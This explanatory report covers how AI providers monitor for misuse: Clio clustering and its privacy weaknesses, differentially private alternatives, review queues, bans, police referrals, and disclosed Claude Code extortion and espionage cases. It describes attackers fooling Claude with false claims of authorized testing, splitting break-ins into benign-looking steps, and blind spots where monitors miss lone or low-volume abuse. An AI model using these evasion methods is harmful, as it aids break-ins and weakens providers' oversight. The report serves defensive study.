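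This result depends on the accuracy of the rating model. The model correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but the researchers had created the private ones by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into clean text. Such details are much easier to recognize than a combination of ordinary facts that together point to one person.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages across 20 known categories. Clio placed 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the researchers gave Clio the 20 categories and it only had to match its own clusters to them, whereas a provider looking for new kinds of abuse has no such list.

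On a second set of synthetic chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Overlapping categories explain part of the drop. Claude was also evasive about these subjects, which probably affected both the test chats and Clio's summaries of them.

Human reviewers checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. The summaries tended to keep the more harmful requests, which matter most for safety.

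Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster titles tend to overstate harm, partly because Clio's instructions slightly favor titles that clearly describe harmful behavior. For example, ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. If a cluster about phishing doubles in size between March and April, the cause could be more phishing or a change in how Clio grouped the conversations. Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with a classifier and to use clusters only for detail.

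### When staff can trace a cluster to an account

In research runs of Clio, employees see only the aggregated results. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, these runs never analyze the behavior of a specific person or customer.

Safety runs omit the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and Anthropic can link their results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff may see these results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read its conversations in a secure environment. The researchers give no numerical threshold for suspicion, so the decision depends on the reviewer's judgment. In 2024, Anthropic took no automated action based on clusters alone, because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong.

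Research runs can also prompt an investigation. In August, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. When clusters reveal violations, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which presumably needs a separate safety run to identify the accounts.

The clearest success came in late September 2024, when Anthropic found a network of automated accounts on the free version of Claude.ai (*Clio*, 2024). Many of the accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation violated the usage policy, but together the conversations formed an unusually large cluster. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

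In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past text-matching software, but their requests stayed similar enough in meaning for Clio to group them.

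Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects trouble but doesn't know what kind. After launching computer use in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and it took action against some of the accounts. Before that year's US elections, a small model picked out conversations related to politics or voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Suspicious clusters often led to more Clio runs and sometimes to manual review. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibited.

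These cases show that clustering can find real abuse, but not how reliably it does so. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the method's precision is unknown. Its recall is even less certain, since Anthropic has no independent record of the coordinated abuse that Clio missed.

### Finding the classifiers' mistakes

Clio can also help a provider check its classifiers. In one test, Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations was, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. A cluster with high ratings and few flags may contain missed violations, while one with low ratings and many flags probably contains false positives.

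The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their own résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content, and 31% of one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules, so these percentages don't measure recall.

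This comparison takes few resources and can find groups of errors that random checks would probably miss. But it reveals an error only if the concern rating is right where the classifier is wrong. Both are applied to one conversation at a time, so both will probably miss a forbidden task spread over many harmless-looking conversations.

### API and agent traffic

The usage results published in 2024 covered only individual users of Claude.ai. Anthropic also ran Clio on some of the API traffic it handles directly, but only for safety investigations, and it kept the results private. It excluded certain accounts, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

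In September 2025, Anthropic published its first analysis of a large share of this API traffic in the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Anthropic found that API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than people on Claude.ai did, and were much more likely to hand over whole tasks. In January, Anthropic (2026) used transcripts from both groups to report on how much autonomy people give Claude. A June report by Anthropic (2026) extended the analysis to Claude Code. These reports are economic research, so they show that the method can process API traffic but not that it finds abuse there.

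Agents are harder to analyze through the API than in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 complete Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. For a February 2026 study of agents, it collected nearly a million tool calls from the API, but it could only examine them individually and could not reconstruct the sessions they came from. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls.

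Analyzing tool calls separately works well for identifying topics but not for detecting multi-step abuse. Reading a configuration file, testing a password and copying a database could be three steps of one break-in, but separately they would probably be grouped into three different clusters, each full of similar calls by honest programmers.

Outside researchers still can't check any of this for API customers. The 2026 pilot gave Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR results from about 250,000 conversations each. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, and all three samples excluded API and business customers.

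### Large networks and lone operators

How well clustering detects multi-step abuse depends mostly on how often the abuse is repeated. Suppose a provider handles 300 million sessions a month and runs Clio on a random sample of one million. A network of 500 accounts with 60 sessions each would have about 100 sessions in the sample. If those sessions contain similar requests, they could make up much of a cluster and determine its title. One person with 60 sessions would have an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample.

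Even if one of that person's sessions is in the sample, it may not affect what an analyst sees. In a research run, a minimum cluster size would remove a cluster containing only that person's sessions. Safety runs have no minimum, but k-means would probably put a single session into a larger cluster with similar requests. In a cluster of 1,000, that session has only a 5% chance of being among the 50 summaries from inside the cluster that the model reads to write the title. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They also keep *k* secret because it could reveal how much coordinated activity can go on before forming a separate cluster.

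A provider could reduce these problems by analyzing all traffic from high-risk accounts instead of a sample, or by using more clusters. Neither change helps if the summaries omit the user's purpose. The job applicant with several false names would still look like an ordinary job seeker, because safety runs apparently keep the instruction to leave out names, which removes the detail that could expose the fraud. The applicant's cover letters and interview answers would also go into different clusters.

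Grouping conversations by something other than topic can help detect violations. Clio can cluster them by the user's prompting style, which might connect accounts that run the same script for different tasks. A provider could also group traffic by account first, as hierarchical summarization does, although this would make an operator with many accounts harder to detect.

Clio is also slower than the real-time clustering system described earlier because it analyzes a stored sample instead of checking each request as it arrives. Like usage reports, it is therefore better suited to detecting long-running spam networks than quick break-ins.

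### What leaked from a copy of Clio

Because Clio's research results are meant for publication, a privacy failure could make users' private information public. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy protections on their own copy of the system. They mixed public chats with 100 synthetic medical conversations and simulated an attacker who could add conversations to the data and read the resulting cluster descriptions. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease.

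When the copy ran on Claude models, the best attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious attack, which gave an answer only when a description revealed the disease, was always right but answered in only 17% of cases. The paper's headline figure of 65% is for Qwen models, whereas Anthropic runs Clio on Claude.

Leaks also became rarer as the dataset grew. With five known symptoms, the cautious attack on the Claude version revealed the disease in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's published analyses have used more conversations, from about 250,000 to over four million, so their rate would probably be even lower. But even at the 2% rate in this test, the attacker learned two people's diagnoses with certainty.

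Most worryingly, 163 cluster descriptions across four model families revealed the target's disease, and the final audit marked none of them as a privacy violation. The auditing model gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Its earlier score of 98% therefore overstates how well it protects people.

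Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring several improvements, such as better filtering of sensitive content. For its 2026 pilot, Anthropic then hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters it planned to release. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

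The two sides still disagree about how realistic the attack is. Anthropic considers it possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the random sample would leave out most planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an acquaintance of an outside researcher might know the details in advance, and that malicious networks already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. They also point out that the audit didn't consider this kind of attacker.

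Anthropic has the better argument about the typical user. The target's conversation also has to be in the sample. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a person with one relevant conversation fails 99.9% of the time because that conversation wasn't sampled. But the Imperial College audit isn't conclusive, because the specialists worked with finished clusters and couldn't add conversations.

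According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use removes personal details, sorts chats under fixed labels, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels make it much harder to leak a sentence from someone's chat, but they can't reveal a kind of abuse that has no label yet.

The attack matters less for safety runs, whose results only authorized staff can see. But it shows that text inside a conversation can change how Clio describes a cluster. In some tests, the descriptions revealed a disease while appearing to summarize an ordinary request for help with a paper. An abuser might use the same weakness to make a suspicious cluster look routine.

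### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy replaces trust in a model's judgment with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. A randomized procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and every set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

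A small ε means the output would be almost as likely without the record. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, plus δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system similar to Clio that has this guarantee. It works as follows:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector, as in Clio.
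2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centers, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that appear too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise, and keeps the most common ones.
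5. Another model writes the cluster description from those keywords alone.

The last model never reads conversation text, so nobody has to trust it to leave out private details. The guarantee holds even if every model in the system ignores its instructions.

The method loses a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared their system with a simplified copy of Clio on public chats and measured how many of the copy's topics their system also found. In the table, the total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the choice of the keyword list.

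| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to 300 at the highest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private k-means algorithm, which places many centers far from any conversation, so a better algorithm might recover some of the loss. An AI judge preferred the private system's summaries in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but this means little because it gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

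Even the "high privacy" setting is a weak formal guarantee, since one conversation could in principle make some result *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than people, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, ε is effectively ten times as large.

The protection can be better in practice than these figures suggest. Annamalai and colleagues ran their cautious attack on a version of URANIA with ε = 25, a very weak setting, and the attack's answers were right only 15 to 51% of the time, depending on the model. They were right 58 to 100% of the time at ε = 50, and always right against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in a description, so the attacker could no longer trust what the description revealed.

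For detecting abuse, differential privacy has a more basic problem. Let *E* be the event that the analysis raises an alarm, and suppose *x* contains one abusive conversation that *x*′ lacks. If the analysis raises a false alarm with probability *f*, the definition gives

recall ≤ *e*^ε · *f* + δ

With ε = 1, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a negligible δ, a differentially private analysis can't exceed 2.7% recall for abuse confined to one conversation, however good the models are. This limit disappears once the abuse spans about five conversations, so a private analysis could still find a spam network. But it can't reliably find one dangerous session, because differential privacy hides the effect of any single conversation. A provider can avoid this conflict by applying differential privacy only to the results it publishes and keeping a separate, restricted version for enforcement.

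## Human review queues

Software acts on some flags without human review, for example when a classifier blocks a reply. The other flags go into a queue, where a person decides whether the traffic violated the policy and what the provider should do about it.

### From flag to decision

The queue receives flags from classifiers, session monitors, usage reports and account scores, as well as outside complaints, which are easy to neglect. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which the campaign group reported harmful ChatGPT replies through OpenAI's web form and rarely got a response.

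The provider's first task is to merge duplicate flags. A monitor that rescores a session after every message can flag the same session 30 times, and a classifier may flag it too. Grouping these flags by session and then by account saves reviewers from rereading the same evidence. It also helps them detect multi-step abuse, because three weak flags on one account are stronger evidence than three weak flags on unrelated accounts.

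Next comes ranking. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft scores how often and how severely an account's traffic sets off its classifiers, whether the pattern is getting worse, and whether the behavior looks intentional, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. A simple way to rank flags is to multiply the probability *p* that a flag is correct by the severity *s* of the harm. A provider short of reviewers might also divide by the reading time *t*:

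priority = *ps*/*t*

Ranking flags by the probability of a violation (*p*) times its severity (*s*), divided by reading time in minutes, makes good use of each reviewer's time but can push long agent sessions to the back of the queue. On an invented severity scale, a spam flag with *p* = 60%, *s* = 1 and a reading time of five minutes scores 0.12. A possible break-in by an agent, with *p* = 10%, *s* = 50 and a reading time of an hour, scores 0.083. One spam flag would delay the break-in case by only five minutes, but a hundred would take up more than a reviewer's whole day. If the provider ignores reading time, the break-in scores 5 and the spam flag 0.6, so the break-in comes first.

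When Anthropic monitors computer use, human reviewers start from an account's usage report and check the exchanges it cites, plus a random sample. Sumers and colleagues write that Anthropic then warns or bans users whose violations the reviewers confirm. The random sample helps reviewers judge whether the cited exchanges are typical. For example, five cited exchanges might show Claude writing fake product reviews, while the sample shows that the customer is building a filter to detect them. The sample is less reliable for finding violations the report left out. If 20 of an account's 400 exchanges were abusive, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 35% of the time.

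Microsoft relies more on automation. By default, an AI model reviews flagged traffic, and a person steps in only if the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. With a manager's approval, staff look up individual requests by ID, which protects customers but probably makes long sessions hard to reconstruct. Once Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. If the abuse is severe or recurring, Microsoft may suspend access without giving the customer that chance.

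Sending human reviewers only the cases the AI reviewer is unsure about saves a lot of reading, but nobody sees the cases in which the AI reviewer is confident and wrong. A model that fails to connect a series of ordinary steps may well be confident that the session is harmless.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained staff assess a flag together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate it for a more detailed review.

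### Fifteen reviewers or 180

The hypothetical provider with 10 million sessions a day had about 1,080 flagged sessions left after two automated stages, and 81 of them were real violations. Reading all the flagged sessions at five minutes each takes 90 hours. If a reviewer can read for six hours a day, the provider needs 15 reviewers on duty each day, which means 21 on staff if each works five days a week.

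Five minutes may be enough to review a short chat or a good summary, but not an agent session with hundreds of tool calls. The table shows what happens if some reviews take an hour.

| Sessions that take an hour | Reading per day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 hours | 15 |
| One in ten | 189 hours | 32 |
| Half | 585 hours | 98 |
| All | 1,080 hours | 180 |

A third automated stage would cut the queue to about 83 sessions, which 14 people could read at an hour per session. It would also discard eight real violations a day, and it would perform this well only if its errors were independent of those made by the earlier stages.

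Even a small staff shortage creates a growing backlog. With 14 reviewers instead of the 15 needed, at five minutes per session, 72 sessions a day go unread. After 30 days, 2,160 are waiting, and a newly flagged session waits just over two days if the reviewers work in order. Detecting a break-in within an hour is then of little use unless software can pause the account in the meantime. Benchmarks measure detection time only up to the flag, but the abuser also benefits from the time the session spends waiting and being read.

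Ranking shortens the wait for the most alarming cases by lengthening it for the rest. With a permanent shortage of reviewers, no one would ever read the 72 lowest-ranked sessions each day. Abuse made up of ordinary steps is likely to be among them, because monitors tend to give it low scores.

Few public figures exist on these delays. For Ireland in the second half of 2025, Snap reports median times from detection to final action of seven minutes or less, but much of what it moderates is short messages and images. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that "0 hours" in its data means up to 30 minutes, and that OpenAI calculates some category medians from subcategory medians without weighting them by volume. A slow subcategory could therefore contain most of the reports and barely affect the published figure.

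### Reviewer error

Because most flags in the queue are false, even careful reviewers can uphold many flags against innocent customers. Suppose they uphold 90% of the 81 true flags and 5% of the 1,000 false ones each day. The provider would then act against 73 violators and 50 innocent customers, so 41% of its actions would be mistakes.

OpenAI wrote in its EU report for 2024 that internal experts regularly check its reviewers' work and give reviewers more training where they see patterns of error. The report doesn't include an error rate for reviewers, and neither do Anthropic's enforcement statistics.

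A provider can have two people judge the same sessions independently, but the raw rate of agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each upheld a random 7.5% of flags would agree 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 95% of sessions, κ would be 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

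Agreement between a reviewer and the software can also be misleading because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's judgment despite evidence against it. Anthropic's procedure for computer use looks vulnerable to this because the reviewer reads the model's conclusion first, and the model chose the exchanges cited to support it. Sumers and colleagues then used the reviewers' verdicts to adjust the summarizer's instructions. If the summaries had swayed those verdicts, the adjustment could have increased agreement without making the reviewers or the summarizer more accurate.

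A provider could measure automation bias by hiding the harm tier the model assigned from half the reviewers, or by adding sessions with known answers and misleading summaries to the queue. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft describes such a test.

Some of the material is also distressing. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. At OpenAI, a moderator checks possible child sexual abuse images that classifiers find in its consumer products. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

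Comparing uploaded images with a database of known images can reduce the number that staff have to review. Such matches accounted for 84% of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the same period (Anthropic, 2026). New images have no match, so a person may still have to judge them.

### Investigators who start from one lead

Routine reviewers decide whether a single flag is correct, while threat investigators start with one lead and look for everything connected to it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Anthropic also monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where abusers may be active.

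The investigator first works out what the account's owner was doing and how. Shared payment details, addresses or prompt templates may then lead to other accounts, each of which needs its own check. Where the evidence allows, Anthropic identifies who is behind the activity. It bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares some findings with governments and other partners. An investigation can uncover much more than the original lead suggested. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts that exposed a fake expert community with its own website and country rankings.

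This approach suits multi-step abuse much better than a five-minute review, because the investigator can ask what many ordinary requests were for. But it doesn't scale, since twenty investigators each spending two weeks on a case would finish about 500 cases a year, while the hypothetical provider's monitors find 81 violations a day.

Investigators also have to decide when to act. An immediate ban limits the harm but warns the operator, who may move to accounts the provider hasn't found yet. Waiting a week to map a spam network is probably reasonable, but it isn't reasonable to wait while an agent copies a hospital's database, even if an early ban means losing track of the attacker. In either case, the provider may have only part of the evidence, because some operators use different companies' models for different stages of their work, as OpenAI noted in February 2026.

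### What reviewers' labels leave out

Each reviewer's verdict can become a training label for the next version of a classifier. False positives are especially useful because they are examples of harmless traffic that the classifier mistook for abuse. When an appeal succeeds, the provider should also correct the label so that the classifier isn't trained to repeat the mistake.

Only flagged traffic gets a label, so the labels underrepresent abuse that the monitors tend to miss. Suppose that 80 of the invented provider's 100 daily violations are familiar and 20 consist of ordinary-looking steps. The monitors flag 76 of the familiar violations and five of the others. The less obvious violations are then 20% of the abuse but only 6% of the labeled violations. A classifier trained on these labels will mostly get better at finding what the monitors already find. Its measured precision may rise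 while three-quarters of the less obvious abuse still goes unnoticed.

The standard remedy is to review some unflagged sessions at random and give each reviewed session a weight based on how likely it was to be chosen. The estimated number of violations is then

*V* = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if reviewed session *i* is a violation and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that session *i* gets reviewed. If reviewers read every flagged session and one in 10,000 of the others, a violation among the flagged sessions counts once and a violation in the random sample counts 10,000 times. The estimate is right on average but almost useless on any given day. It is 81 if the sample contains no violations and 10,081 if it contains one. The same weights in training would let a single session dominate the classifier.

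### Auditing what nobody flagged

A random audit of unflagged traffic is the most direct way to estimate recall, but rare violations require an enormous sample. If a share *p* of unflagged sessions are violations, the number of sessions that reviewers must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The invented provider misses 19 violations among about 10 million unflagged sessions a day, so *p* is 1.9 in a million and *n* is about 1.6 million. Reviewing that many sessions at five minutes each would occupy all 15 reviewers for four years, and they would still learn little about the true rate from finding a single violation.

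A smaller audit that finds nothing is easy to overinterpret. If reviewers read 10,000 sessions, which would take the whole team nine days, and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 0.03%. At that rate, there could still be 3,000 missed violations a day compared with the 81 caught, so recall could be as low as 3%.

Auditing the most suspicious unflagged traffic takes much less work. Each day, the first monitor flags about 99,000 sessions that the second monitor then clears. Nine of these are violations, or one in 11,000. Reading 33,000 of these sessions would take the team about a month and give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But the audit would not cover the ten violations that the first monitor missed, which are probably the most ordinary-looking.

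A strong AI model could screen a random sample of millions of sessions and pass only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. This audit would miss any violations the model can't detect. Outside reports provide another check. If other companies report 20 abusive accounts and the provider had already flagged eight of them, its recall is roughly 40% for the kind of abuse that outsiders notice.

Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from auditing a random sample of unflagged traffic. Microsoft lets its reviewers open Azure customers' prompts and replies only if its system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. OpenAI has people periodically check its automated moderation's output, but its 2024 report doesn't give the sample size or the number of errors found.

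### Bans and appeals

After a reviewer confirms a violation, the provider can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the violation, past violations and legal requirements among the factors the company considers. A ban may extend to the same user's other accounts.

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. The table combines figures for late 2024 from Anthropic (2025) with figures from Anthropic's August 2025 update and two later updates.

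| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from their late 2025 level, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase. Many of the bans may involve fraudulent accounts or accounts from unsupported countries, which software can often detect without a person judging any text.

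The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 875 people, so software presumably makes most of these decisions. The 2,200 daily appeals would need only 31 reviewers at the same pace. For many banned users, an appeal may be the first time a person reviews the case.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the share of bans that are wrongful, because only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed in early 2026. Innocent people probably have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do, but many may not bother, and Anthropic is judging its own decisions. The overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share of wrongful bans would be 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably between the two. Anthropic also doesn't separate API customers from chatbot users, or misuse by agents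 from anything else.

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for bans or appeals. Its EU figures cover ChatGPT and other consumer services, but not the API. The figures include warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content, so they are not a count of bans.

Outside appeals bodies can disagree sharply with the companies they review. The Appeals Centre Europe ruled against social media companies in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People who appeal to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most, and the centre covers platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, not AI providers. Still, this level of disagreement is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's 10.6% as an independent measure of its accuracy.

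### When a reviewer should call the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It first investigates potentially serious cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and consults mental health experts on difficult ones. A user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time to meet the threshold.

OpenAI's most disputed decision concerns the attacker who killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and sent it to human review. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it banned the account but did not find credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for telling the police. The Standard, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to act.

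The ban also didn't keep the user out. According to The Canadian Press (2026), OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police named the attacker. The company has since changed its threshold for reporting accounts and said it would report the first account if it found it today (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*).

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and others affected by the shooting filed 30 more in September. Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* that the provincial government also sued, arguing that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. 정 (2026), in the legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, separates what OpenAI admits from what is still disputed. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and didn't call the police. The plaintiffs say that its safety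 team recommended a call and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that those executives took part. Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were or whether a call would have stopped the attack.

Reporting more people also has drawbacks. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to charges or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI cites as a success the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June, before the quarter began. His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A reviewer would hardly consider a user's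 messages alone enough context for a ban.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, and criticizes the company for not publishing a threshold for such reports. Referrals may be harder to make for API traffic, because the provider often knows only the customer and would have to ask who the end user was. Asking takes time, and if the customer is the one planning the harm, it also warns them.

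정 identifies an uncomfortable incentive in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, which is that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that doesn't. 정 proposes settling in advance who decides on a referral and by what criteria, and keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision.

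## How disclosed cases of agentic abuse were found

Anthropic's threat investigators publish accounts of some of the operations they shut down. These are the best public evidence of how detection works against real abusers, because benchmarks include only the abuse that researchers thought of. But the accounts mostly describe the attacks, and often include only a sentence or two about detection.

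Time to detection is especially hard to work out because Anthropic usually reports how long a campaign, or part of it, lasted, and seldom when it was first flagged. The reported length can include days after investigators discovered the campaign and omit earlier activity they never traced.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) reports that a criminal used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and write ransom demands. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

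Investigators found the extortion case through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they were looking for abuse rather than following up an alarm. Anthropic discloses this only in passing, in a later case study about a Chinese group, which it says it found the same way as "the first case". Anthropic doesn't say when the extortion began, but 17 possible victims in a month suggests that the attacker was active for at least several weeks.

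The attacker kept a file of standing instructions that gave Claude Code context for every interaction. In it, the attacker claimed that the work was authorized security testing, which would have given a monitor an innocent explanation for any suspicious command. But the file also contained detailed attack methods and rules for choosing targets, so not every exchange looked harmless. Finding the case still took a manual search, which is a bad sign.

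Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It then began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method meant to ensure that its standard enforcement system captures similar behavior. The second method's stated purpose suggests that the standard system had missed this operation. Anthropic has not published recall or false-positive figures for either the classifier or the second method.

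The Chinese group in the later case study used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic may have discovered the group before the nine months ended, because it reports extra monitoring and new detection systems in this case but doesn't mention a ban.

### Espionage against about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code to carry out most of the work in attempted break-ins at about 30 companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

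This is the most informative case for multi-step abuse, because the group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", so the evidence was the accumulated activity.

Anthropic doesn't say what kind of monitor detected the activity. Its word "sustained" could describe an unusually long session, a high volume of requests from an account, or a series of weak classifier flags that accumulated. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. No human hacker could match that rate, but a team of ordinary coding agents might, so volume alone would be a poor signal. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day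 after publication.

The report also omits the start date. Sessions spanned several days, and some break-ins succeeded before Anthropic detected the operation. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. In an example from the report, Claude needed two to six hours to extract and sort a victim's database. Even at six hours each, an account identified only on the tenth day would have had time for about 40 such extractions after the first flag. The bans also couldn't undo the successful break-ins, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

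Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early, as well as techniques for investigating large operations spread over many accounts. It had identified the data-extortion campaign in June, three months before it found the espionage campaign. The changes it made then may have helped an automated system notice the espionage, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

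### Three break-in campaigns reported in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers far more cases and gives much more detail about the attackers, but less detail about how Anthropic caught those who used agents for break-ins. The company labels each group with a number and "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group".

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that used agents to run phishing campaigns, steal mail and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Investigators identified more than 20 targeted organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic doesn't say what exposed the operation, how long it ran or when it issued the bans. It says it disrupted every operation in the report and learned from each, but doesn't describe any specific change to its safeguards.

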